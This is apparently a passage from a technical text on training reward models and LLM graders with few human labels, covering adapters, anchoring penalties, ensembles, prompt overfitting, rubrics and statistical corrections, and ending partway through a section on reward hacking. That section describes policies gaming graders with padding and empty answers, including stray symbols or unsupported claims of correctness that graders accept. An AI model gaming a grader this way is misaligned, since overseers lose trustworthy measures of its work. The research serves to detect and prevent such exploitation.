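A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) lets training change the network's internal features, but only in a few directions. It leaves each large weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, B and A contain 131,072 trained numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Adapters throughout an 8-billion-parameter network can still add up to tens of millions of trained weights, far more than the number of labels most developers have.

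Galatolo and Beloucif compared an adapter with a linear head, training both on the same 500 labelled pairs and the same 600-million-parameter model.

| Dataset | Adapter | Linear head |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 56.5% | 57.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 57.2% | 62.1% |
| Nectar | 85.5% | 75.3% |

The linear head did slightly better on the noisy HH-RLHF labels and clearly better on UltraFeedback. On Nectar, where the preferred answer seems to be much easier to recognise, it did ten points worse. A developer with 500 labels can't choose the right restriction from the number of labels alone.

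### Penalties for moving away from the pretrained network

A developer can penalise changes to a model's weights instead of limiting which weights can change. Le and colleagues tested this on *weak labels*, meaning labels from a less capable model. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on half of a preference dataset, used it to label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on those labels. They tested the larger model on new pairs from the same dataset and on datasets not used in training.

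Their method, ANCHOR, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For each word of an answer, it measures the squared distance between the two networks' internal states at the last layer. The training loss is

log loss on the weak labels + λ × average squared distance

The network can still learn new features, but training penalises every change in how it represents an answer. The table shows accuracy after training on HelpSteer3, where each half contained 8,854 pairs. L2-SP is an older method that penalises changes in the weights instead of the internal states.

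| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1B model that supplied the labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| 8B, adapter of rank 16 | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| 8B, adapter of rank 8 | 75.5% | 55.8% | 70.0% |
| 8B, early stopping | 76.5% | 56.8% | 70.2% |
| 8B, L2-SP | 76.7% | 57.1% | 72.9% |
| 8B, ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| 8B, rank 16, trained on the original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

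Every restriction improved accuracy on the unseen datasets. Halving the adapter's rank helped least and slightly lowered accuracy on HelpSteer3 itself. ANCHOR recovered most of what the model had lost by learning from weak labels, but increased training time by about 14%.

Across all the datasets, Le and colleagues measured the effect of weak labels separately from the effect of moving to a new dataset. A reward model trained on one dataset's original labels scored 5.2 points lower on another dataset than a model trained on that other dataset. Using weak labels lowered the score by a further 1.15 points with ordinary training and 0.23 points with ANCHOR. The ANCHOR penalty therefore removed most of the loss caused by weak labels, but hardly any of the loss caused by changing datasets.

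Too strong a penalty stops the model from learning the labels. Of the three strengths that Le and colleagues tried, the weakest was best or tied for best in all nine comparisons, so an even weaker penalty might work better. When they trained a Qwen model on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was 2.6 points lower than that of the small model that had supplied its labels.

The evidence about policies is limited. Reward models trained with ANCHOR picked the best of four answers 2.2 percentage points more often than those trained the ordinary way, but Le and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of the reward models.

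Keeping a reward model close to its starting network also keeps the preferences already built into that network. Galatolo and Beloucif studied PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In a pretrained model, the average internal states for chosen and rejected replies clearly differed, but after the usual alignment training the difference was much smaller or gone. If alignment has removed the features that a group's preferences depend on, a frozen or anchored reward model will have trouble learning those preferences from a few labels. All the Llama models in the table had been through alignment training.

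### Information bottlenecks

An *information bottleneck* limits how much a reward model's score can depend on about each answer. The network turns an answer into a short list of features, and for each feature it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model draws the feature's value at random from that bell curve and computes the score from the draws. Training minimises

log loss + β × ½ × sum over features of (μ² + σ² − 2 ln σ − 1)

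The second term is the KL divergence between the feature's distribution and a standard bell curve. It is zero for a feature with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every answer, which carries no information. For a feature with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, it is 2.3 nats, so the network uses the feature only if it lowers the log loss by more than 2.3β.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this to reward models in *InfoRM* and reported less overoptimisation in the resulting policies. They also found that the compressed features of an overoptimised policy's answers tended to be outliers, which a developer can watch for during training without a gold score.

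An information bottleneck removes details that don't help to predict the labels, such as a phrase that happens to appear in one mislabelled pair. But response length does help to predict them and takes little information to encode, so the reward model can still use it as a shortcut.

As β rises, the model drops features on which people disagree long before features on which they agree, because disagreement makes a feature less useful for lowering the loss. Using a feature that identifies an answer 90% of people prefer lowers the expected log loss by 0.37 nats compared with guessing, but the reduction is only 0.02 nats if the split is 60–40.

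### Variational reward models and PAC-Bayes bounds

*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second random component to this design, a set of weights for objectives such as honesty and helpfulness. The model draws these weights for each prompt and computes the score from them and the answer's features. The loss penalises information in both the weights and the features, and a further term pulls the weights towards the preferred answer's scores on each objective.

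A 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, which contains 64,000 GPT-4 annotations, was more accurate on RewardBench than an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 76.7%, for safety and 89.7%, compared with 86.6%, for reasoning.

The policies mostly improved too. The win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 55.3% to 65.5% for a 7-billion-parameter policy and from 60.4% to 84.0% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, the smaller policy gained 10.6 points and the larger one lost 3.3. GPT-4o judged these comparisons and GPT-4 had labelled the training data, so the gains may partly reflect preferences that the two models share. Liu and colleagues didn't track a gold score during training, so it's unclear whether the policies overoptimised less or had a more accurate grader from the start.

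They also prove a *PAC-Bayes* bound, a type of guarantee that charges a learner for how far it moves from a distribution fixed before it saw the data. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

error on new pairs ≤ error on training pairs + √[(D + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln N + 8) / (2N − 1)]

where N is the number of training pairs and D is the total KL divergence. In most bounds of this type, D measures how far the network's weights have moved, so it is a single charge that more data can outweigh. In this one, D adds up the information the model uses about every training pair, so it grows with N. If each pair uses 1 nat, the last term stays near 0.71 however many labels there are. Bringing it down to 0.1 would require an average below 0.02 nats per pair, which leaves the model with almost no information about the answers.

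The formula also has no penalty term for the network's weights, although training fits them to the same labels. It therefore doesn't show that a variational reward model overfits less than an ordinary one.

Even a tight bound would guarantee little about the regret of a policy optimised against the grader, because the bound covers only new pairs from the same source as the training pairs. Extending the guarantee to a trained policy also requires a KL limit, as it does for a low test error.

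### Pretraining a grader on unlabelled comparisons

The opposite approach leaves the capacity alone and supplies more signal. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, get that signal from comparisons that nobody has to label. Their method, POLAR, has two stages:

1. Many different language models answer the same prompts. The grader receives one answer as a reference and learns to give a higher score to another answer by the same model than to an answer by a different model.
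2. People rank three answers to a prompt. The grader receives the best one as the reference and learns to score the second above the third.

The first stage trains the grader to detect differences between answers, without indicating which answers are better. The grader then only has to learn from the human rankings which differences matter.

POLAR did far better than existing reward models on static tests. The 7-billion-parameter version picked the preferred answer to science and technology questions 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best existing model. But unlike the others, POLAR had been trained to use a reference answer, although Dou and colleagues also tried adding the reference to the other models' prompts.

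In an ablation, an 8-billion-parameter policy was trained against reward models of two sizes, all fitted to the same human rankings. The table shows the policy's average score on 20 benchmarks after training.

| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Ordinary | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With a reference answer | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| With a reference answer and unlabelled pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

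Pretraining added 2.4 points with the larger reward model and 3.1 with the smaller one. Dou and colleagues note that the versions without pretraining were competitive in preference accuracy, so a static test would have missed much of this benefit. Training the policy directly to imitate the reference answers gave no improvement.

Apart from the pretraining, POLAR's main drawback is that every training prompt needs a reference answer. The method also rewards similarity to that answer, so a good solution of a different kind may get a low score. If the reference reflects one group's taste, the scores will reflect it too.

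### Using a few labels to label many pairs

Galatolo and Beloucif fit a linear head to 500 human-labelled pairs, use it to label 50,000 more, and train the policy on those with DPO or a similar method. Fitting the head takes less than a minute, and labelling the other pairs adds about 70% to policy training time.

The 50,000 new labels help because they reflect the assumption that a simple function of the network's existing features can describe people's preferences. Like any learned grader's scores, they add no information about those preferences. On HH-RLHF, the head matched 57–62% of the human labels.

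When both methods started from the same 500 human labels, DPO on the head's labels beat DPO directly on the human labels for four of the five policies and lost for the smallest. For a 14-billion-parameter policy, an LLM judge preferred the version trained on the head's labels 47% of the time and the version trained on human labels 29% of the time, and the rest were ties. Training directly on human labels became better once there were somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 of them.

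Suppose a quarter of the human labels are wrong at random, and the head agrees with 60% of all the human labels. Its true accuracy is then 70%, and by the (1 − 2e)² rule, 50,000 of its labels should be worth about 32,000 human ones if its errors are also random. The crossover shows that they were worth no more than 2,500, probably because the head repeats the same mistakes, so extra pairs don't average them out. Label smoothing made DPO less sensitive to the head's errors.

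Galatolo and Beloucif also report that IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less, did about as well with the head's labels as with 50,000 human ones. That result is hard to interpret because, on both UltraFeedback and Nectar, IPO policies trained on random labels beat those trained on the head's labels for all five models.

### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained reward models whose scores are combined. Each model can still fit chance patterns in its labels, but an error counts for less if the other models don't share it. Three common ways to combine the scores are to take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the average.

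Suppose three reward models score three answers, A, B and C. A is good. B is poor, but the first model overrates it because of a wrong label. C is padded, and all three models overrate it because labellers tended to choose longer answers.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
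| B | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.50 | 2.4 | 2.50 |

If the policy can write only A and B, averaging still rewards B, while the two cautious rules reward A. If it can also write C, all three rules reward C, because disagreement between the models reveals an error only when some of them don't make it.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested the cautious rules with a gold model. In best-of-n selection, the rules practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved the gold score of the selected answers by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they always reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. The improvement held up when 25% of the labels were wrong, but those labels were flipped at random, and random errors are the kind that separately trained models are least likely to share.

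Correlated errors limit what averaging can do. If each of m reward models has an error variance of v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average has an error variance of

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

When a single model's error variance equals the variance of quality, selecting by score gives half of the improvement that the scores imply. Averaging five models with independent errors raises that to 83%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models gives 63%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%.

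Reward models that start from the same pretrained network are likely to have correlated errors. If the network represents a true claim and a plausible false one in almost the same way, every reward model built on it has trouble distinguishing them. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues compared ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in later training. Separate pretraining worked better, and both types of ensemble beat a single reward model. But some kinds of reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors.

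A linear head with a quadratic penalty on its weights has only one solution that minimises the loss. Fully trained heads on the same pretrained network and the same labels are therefore identical, and an ensemble of them adds nothing. To get different heads, the developer has to use different labels or different pretrained networks. Pretraining separate networks is expensive, so many ensembles share one.

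Taking the lowest score or penalizing variance can also discard real preferences. B might have been a good, original answer that only the first model had learned to score highly, because it fit the relevant labels more closely than the other two did. Both rules would still penalize B as if the first model's high score were an error, and a policy trained with either rule would learn to avoid similar answers.

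## Fitting an LLM grader to a small set of human judgements

A developer can overfit an LLM grader without training any weights, by revising its instructions, rubric, examples and pass mark until its verdicts agree with a small set of human labels. Restricting the trainable weights doesn't prevent this.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

Suppose a developer tests 50 prompts on 100 labelled answers, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 75%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or 4.3 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent Gaussian draws is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt will appear to be about 85% accurate. On new answers it will still be right 75% of the time.

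Real prompts make correlated errors. Fifty wordings given to the same model produce the same verdict on most answers, so an easy set of answers raises all their scores together. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected lead is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors.

| Prompts tried | Best apparent accuracy, independent errors | Best apparent accuracy, correlation 0.8 |
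|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 82% | 78% |
| 50 | 85% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 81% |

Correlation between the 50 prompts' scores reduces only the error from picking the highest-scoring one. All 50 can still score several points too high if the developer happened to label answers that are easy to grade.

Picking the highest-scoring prompt helps if some prompts really are better. If the prompts' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and the test errors are independent, the top scorer of 50 will score about 11 points above average, but its true accuracy will be about 2 points above average.

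A developer who reads the disagreements and adds an instruction to fix each one can overfit faster than this, because every revision targets particular labels. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports a likely case. The researchers labelled 540 answers and repeatedly revised a grading prompt so that DeepSeek V4 Pro's grades would match the labels more closely. DeepSeek's weighted kappa with the human labels was 0.555 on those answers but only 0.350 on 108 held-out ones. Kimi, another grader they tested, scored 0.712 on the first set and 0.711 on the second. With only 108 held-out answers, chance may explain some of DeepSeek's drop, but the prompt may also have become fitted to how DeepSeek in particular responds to instructions.

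Programs now do this kind of fitting too, sometimes with very few labels. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) had a program use 20 labelled samples to choose examples for the grader's prompt, then tested the result on 10 more samples. Agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86. On one of the graded qualities, completeness, the number of half-point disagreements fell from seven to five. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) added five labelled examples per criterion to the prompts of four small models. Agreement rose by 5 to 12 points for three of them, but with only 44 test cases, an agreement rate of 70% has a 95% interval of about 14 points either way.

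Small changes in wording can change a grader's verdicts, so a search over many wordings can find one that matches a small set of human judgements by chance. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded safety rules without changing their meaning and found that graders changed some of their verdicts. Of the four graders, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under one set of rules and the most sensitive under another.

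The most reliable remedy is a fresh test set that the developer uses only after choosing the prompt. If she sees the result and revises the prompt again, the test set becomes part of the tuning data, so she must either check it rarely or label more answers. *SPEAR* (2026), a program that rewrites grading prompts, had 94 training labels for one hiring application and 130 validation labels collected two weeks later, and the researchers split the later batch again for a held-out check. On a separate reasoning benchmark, they followed earlier practice and used the same examples to guide the search and report the result, so that score is partly due to luck in which prompt was selected.

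Developers should also report how many variants they tried. An accuracy of 85% on 100 labels means much less if it is the best of 50 results than if it is the only one.

### Fine-tuned graders

With thousands of labels, a developer can train the LLM grader's weights instead of revising its prompt. In an early example, *JudgeLM* (2023) reported that a grader trained on GPT-4's verdicts could surpass GPT-4 on some tests, including the paper's own validation set.

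*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested JudgeLM and three other fine-tuned graders on one another's tasks. The 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM scored 82% on its own test set, close to GPT-4's 84%, but 68% on another grader's test set, where GPT-4 scored 76%. Prometheus, one of the other three, was trained to grade single answers and beat GPT-4 at that task. On JudgeLM's test set, it was right only 25% of the time when it chose between two answers directly, and 54% of the time when Huang and colleagues had it grade each answer separately and compared the grades.

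The fine-tuned graders also did worse than guessing on pairs in which the wrong answer was longer or more fluent. Two of them gave about the same results when asked to judge a single quality, such as factual accuracy, as they did with their usual prompts, so they seemed to have stopped following instructions.

To find out what fine-tuning teaches LLM graders, Huang and colleagues trained three models on the same data. The first wrote its verdict in words, the second used the same network but output only a category, and the third was DeBERTa, an older network that developers use mainly for classification. They scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test. Their verdicts agreed with one another much more closely than with GPT-4's (F1 scores of 83–85 against about 65). An LLM grader trained this way behaves like an ordinary classifier for one task, and combining several in an ensemble would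 remove few of their errors.

Those graders were based on models from 2023, but a later study found some of the same weakness in newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained graders with 8 and 24 billion parameters to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. On mathematics, every grader trained on weaker models' answers was less accurate on stronger models' answers. This drop alone doesn't prove that the graders had overfitted, because stronger models may make errors that are harder to spot. Retraining on stronger models' answers is a better test because it compares two graders on the same answers. Retraining helped every time, by up to 7.6 points for the largest grader.

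Nearly all the graders also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions they had seen in training. The 24-billion-parameter grader had the largest drop under every training method, which is consistent with higher-capacity graders memorising more about their training questions. Its larger drop doesn't mean it was less accurate than the other graders on new questions. The labels came from known answers, so human labelling errors didn't cause these drops.

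More recent models have weakened the case for fine-tuning when the task is to check answers. *SLMJury* (2026) found that Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model with no special training as a grader, agreed with the reference verdicts 89.6% of the time across eight benchmarks, and a 4-billion-parameter model reached 87.8%. The best graders scored 92–97% on mathematics but only 76–80% on a test of common sense. These benchmarks have known answers, so the result doesn't extend to matters of taste, such as the quality of short stories, which Raychev and colleagues' graders had to be trained to judge.

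Fitting a single number is much safer than fitting a whole network. A *temperature* rescales how confident a grader is without changing which answers it ranks higher. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), temperatures fitted on one subject and used on another reduced the average calibration error in one experiment from 0.37 to 0.20, but made predictions worse in about 8% of transfers. Fitting the temperature on the new subject with the same number of labels worked even better. But a temperature can't improve the graders' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which stayed at 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

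### Rubrics from 70 comparisons

A developer can also use her labels to write a rubric. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, automated this with the following procedure:

1. Show a language model a pair of answers and the human choice, and have it write criteria that explain the choice.
2. Give the criteria to a grader and check whether it picks the preferred answer. If it doesn't, have the model revise the criteria, up to ten times.
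3. After every ten pairs, combine the new criteria with the old ones and keep a varied subset.
4. Stop when new criteria add little, then group the remaining ones under five headings.

The third step turns each criterion into a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents its meaning. It then looks for the set R with the highest *coding rate*,

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

where the columns of E are the embeddings, |R| is the number of criteria, and ε is 0.5. If the embeddings have length one, a single criterion has a rate of 0.80. Adding a duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding a criterion with an unrelated meaning raises it to 1.10. The procedure therefore drops repetition, and it stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria.

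With this rubric, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 74.4% to 80.9%. A Skywork reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that a few explicit criteria can replace a large amount of training. But a different Skywork model, built on Llama, averaged 90.9% across the four benchmarks they used, higher than any rubric-guided grader, including one based on Claude Sonnet 4 (88.9%). The rubric-guided graders also combined several votes per verdict, which takes more computation than one pass through a reward model.

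It isn't clear how much the 70 human choices contributed. Criteria derived from human preferences and from GPT-4's preferences gave almost the same average accuracy (84.6% and 84.4%). In a test with a 32-billion-parameter grader, accuracy was 75.6% with no rubric, 79.1% with criteria picked at random from the pool, and 82.3% with the full method. Much of the benefit may come from giving the grader any sensible list of criteria, which a language model could write without labels. Comparing the method with such a list would help test this.

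Xie and colleagues also used the grader to label pairs for DPO. The resulting 7-billion-parameter policy won 54.2% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, and 57.0% after a correction for style. A policy trained with Skywork's labels fell from 55.1% to 50.3% after the same correction, which suggests that the rubric rewarded length and formatting less than Skywork's reward model did. The Skywork result came from another paper, so the training may have differed in other ways.

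#### Whether a rubric restricts the grader

Limiting a grader to a short list of criteria restricts it very little. Seventy choices between two answers contain at most 70 bits of information, and a list of 60 criteria has ample room to encode all of them. Any protection against overfitting has to come from the criteria being general, like "the reply answers the question", which applies to almost every pair, rather than "the reply mentions running shoes", which might decide only one. Xie and colleagues keep some details from individual pairs in their rubrics and say these details help the grader reason by analogy.

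The procedure also doesn't average out wrong labels. If a labeller clicked the wrong reply, the second step keeps revising the criteria until one justifies her choice, and a capable language model can usually find one. The third step doesn't use the labels again and favours criteria that differ from the others, so a strange criterion written to explain a mistake may well survive. One such criterion among 60 probably does little harm on most answers, and a developer can read the list and delete it, which she can't do with a reward model's weights.

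Even with a good rubric, the grader has a lot of latitude in judging whether a reply is clear or accurate. A poor rubric can make the grader worse. *C2* (2026) found that a trained reasoning grader became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself. *OpenRubrics* (2025) trains one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to apply it. This can produce more specific criteria, but it requires training weights, which Xie and colleagues wanted to avoid.

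### Criteria that change during grading

All these methods assume that the labels record one fixed set of preferences, but people often work out what they want while grading. Someone judging summaries of the beach post might at first check only that each one mentions the date. After reading several that invent details, she might decide that accuracy matters more and lower some of her earlier grades.

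In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine practitioners a tool that suggested criteria, asked them to mark outputs as good or bad, and selected automatic checks that matched those marks. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also led them to revise the criteria, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. Some went back and changed earlier grades. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) also found that people revised their criteria as they worked, often making them more specific.

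*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that evaluators who had seen outputs tended to add criteria about formatting and readability. It raises the question of whether these evaluators were discovering what they care about or reacting to quirks of the outputs they saw. If the next model formats its answers well, those criteria will no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. In that case, the evaluators have overfitted to a small sample, as a grader can.

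Drift also makes a labelled set inconsistent. Suppose a labeller changes her criteria halfway through 100 answers, and the old and new criteria give different verdicts on 20% of them. A grader that follows her final criteria perfectly will match only about 90% of the labels, and a developer who revises the prompt to reach 95% will make the grader worse. Regrading the early answers once the criteria have settled fixes this, as does labelling the test set last.

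A policy's answers keep changing during training, so the grading criteria may never become final. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of answers during training and adds new criteria to the rubric as new errors appear. It reports gains of up to 8 points over training with human-written rubrics alone.

### Correcting a grader's average score

A developer often needs to know only how good a policy is on average, and a small labelled sample can correct a biased grader for that purpose. Suppose the grader accepts or rejects each answer. Let f be its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and m its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. If a share θ of the policy's answers is correct, the grader accepts a share

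p = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (1 − f − m)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for LLM graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a grader with f = 0.3 and m = 0.1. If half of a policy's answers are correct, this grader accepts 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% of them. The correction gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50%. If the policy improves to 60% correct, the acceptance rate rises only to 66%, so the raw score also understates the improvement.

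The developer has to estimate f and m from human labels, and dividing by 1 − f − m enlarges any error in those estimates. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect labelled answers, the corrected score for the policy that is right half the time has a standard error of about 4.6 points, no matter how many more answers the grader scores. If people instead check 200 of the policy's answers and the grader isn't used, the standard error is 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues show that, when the policy is right half the time and the grader is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, the correction beats human labels alone only if the grader's accuracy is above about 85%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers, was accurate enough.

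*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method of that name, which makes better use of the same labels. It takes the grader's average verdict over a large set of answers and adds the average human verdict minus the average grader verdict on a small labelled set. Suppose a grader accepts 60% of 10,000 answers. On 200 other answers from the same policy, it accepts 58% and people accept 49%. The estimated human acceptance rate is then 60 + (49 − 58) = 51%.

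A developer can also give the grader less weight:

θ = λ × (grader's average on the unlabelled answers) + average of (human verdict − λ × grader's verdict) on the labelled answers

With λ = 0, the estimate is the average of the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased, because the formula estimates the grader's bias from the labelled answers and subtracts it. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) chooses λ from the data to minimise the variance, so a poor grader gets little weight.

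According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in human verdicts that the grader explains. For the grader with f = 0.3 and m = 0.1, and a policy that is right half the time, R² is 0.375. With 200 labels and plenty of unlabelled answers, the standard error falls from 3.5 percentage points to 2.8. The rule is less reliable with fewer than 20 labels.

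The labels used for the correction must not be the ones used to tune the prompt. A tuned grader agrees with its tuning labels more closely than with new ones, so the measured difference between the grader and the human labels would be too small. A developer with only one set of labels can split it into parts, fit the grader on all but one, measure its errors on the part left out, and repeat for each part. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, found this consistently more powerful than setting aside a fixed share of the labels for fitting.

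### Why the correction fails when the policy trains on the grader

The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the share of correct answers to change but assumes f and m stay the same. Those rates depend on the policy as well as the grader, because some policies make errors that are easier to catch.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a grader's errors can reverse the ranking of two models even when nobody has trained a policy on the grader. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, as the grader, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, because the grader was much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated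 its lead at about 15 points.

Training a policy on the grader raises the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers. Suppose the policy that is right half the time trains on the grader with f = 0.3 and m = 0.1. It gets no better at the task, but it learns to write wrong answers that the grader accepts 80% of the time, so the overall acceptance rate rises from 60% to 85%. With the old error rates, the correction estimates accuracy at (0.85 − 0.30)/0.60, or 92%, although half of the answers are still wrong. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels subtracts the original 10-point gap between acceptance rate and accuracy, which gives an estimate of 75%.

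Training on the corrected score doesn't help either. The correction subtracts a constant from the grader's average and divides by another constant, so the policy with the highest raw score also has the highest corrected score. The division only changes the relative weight of any KL penalty. The correction estimates how many accepted answers are wrong but doesn't identify them, so every accepted wrong answer still gets the full reward.

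Fresh human labels on the trained policy's own answers make the estimate valid again for that version of the policy. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses a small labelled sample from each policy to test whether an earlier calibration still holds, and doesn't apply the calibration if the test fails. A developer who wants to follow a policy through training therefore has to pay for new labels, perhaps 200, for each checkpoint she wants to measure.

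## How policies exploit LLM graders

An LLM grader's score can differ from an answer's true quality because the grader favours certain kinds of answer, or because its verdicts vary at random. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

score = true quality + bias + noise

They define exploitation as a rise in the average bias of the grader's scores while the average quality of the policy's answers stalls or falls.

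A small bias can matter more than much larger noise. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per training step, half of them padded, and padding doesn't affect quality. The grader overrates padded answers by 0.05, and every score also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a single step, the difference between the two groups' average scores has a standard error of 0.0625, so the padded answers average lower about one time in five. But the bias favors padding at every step. Over 300 steps it adds up to 15, while the standard error of the total is only about 1.1, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps.

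A fixed error in an LLM grader, like label noise that a reward model has fitted, acts as a bias if it depends on something the policy can repeat. It averages out only if it depends on details that the policy never repeats.

### Exact matching and LLM checking

An exact-match checker leaves no room for judgment, and it typically errs by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used a rule-based checker of this kind for its gold score, comparing the policy's last boxed answer with the known one. The researchers checked 200 answers by hand and disagreed with the checker on five, all of them correct answers that the policy hadn't put in a box.

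LLM graders make both false acceptances and false rejections, but the weaker graders' errors are mostly false acceptances. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared several graders' verdicts on whether answers to science questions met particular criteria with the majority verdict of three frontier models. About 20% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were false acceptances and 4% were false rejections. The figures were 31% and 1.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 5.5% and 2.4% for the much more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

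If a checker rejects correct answers that aren't in a box, the policy can collect the reward by solving the problem and boxing the result, but a grader that accepts wrong answers lets the policy collect it without solving anything. False rejections can still harm training. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment with complicated mathematical answers, training with a rule-based checker produced a much weaker policy than training with a good LLM grader.

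Exact matching is also impossible for most tasks that developers want LLM graders for. Nobody can list every good short story or every sound piece of medical advice, so the grader must be able to accept texts that nobody anticipated. This also lets it accept bad ones, and a policy in training tries thousands of new texts at every stage. A stricter rubric can narrow what the grader accepts, but one strict enough to exclude every bad answer would probably exclude some good ones too.

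### Which flaw a policy exploits first

An LLM grader can be exploitable even when its task leaves little room for judgment. The seven graders in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* were given the correct integer answer to each mathematics problem and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. Six of them often accepted at least one kind of answer that contained no mathematics, such as stray symbols or an unsupported claim to be correct.

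A policy can't exploit a flaw that it never tries. The researchers therefore multiply the policy's rate of producing each kind of empty answer by the grader's rate of accepting it, and call the result the flaw's *exposure*:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the flaw × grader's acceptance rate

Each training step used 256 answers. If 2% of them have a flaw that the grader accepts 60% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3 rewarded answers per step. The grader might accept another flaw 90% of the time, but if only 0.5% of answers have it, the exposure is about 1.2. The first flaw is the greater risk, although the grader catches it more often.

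To test this, the researchers had to train the flaws into their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, because it had produced only 19 empty answers in 174,760 attempts. They took 2,000 of its correct answers, replaced about a quarter of them with 14 kinds of empty answer, and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. A flaw's frequency therefore didn't depend on how often the graders accepted it.

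Of the 36 main runs, 33 had planted flaws and three did not. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited when the share of test answers that had the flaw, were wrong and still passed the grader rose by at least five percentage points in two successive checks. This happened in 12 runs. The table compares four ways of predicting exploitation. The AUROC, measured on the 24 runs with the four main graders, shows how well each method separates exploited flaws from the rest.

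| Predictor | Ranked the first exploited flaw highest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
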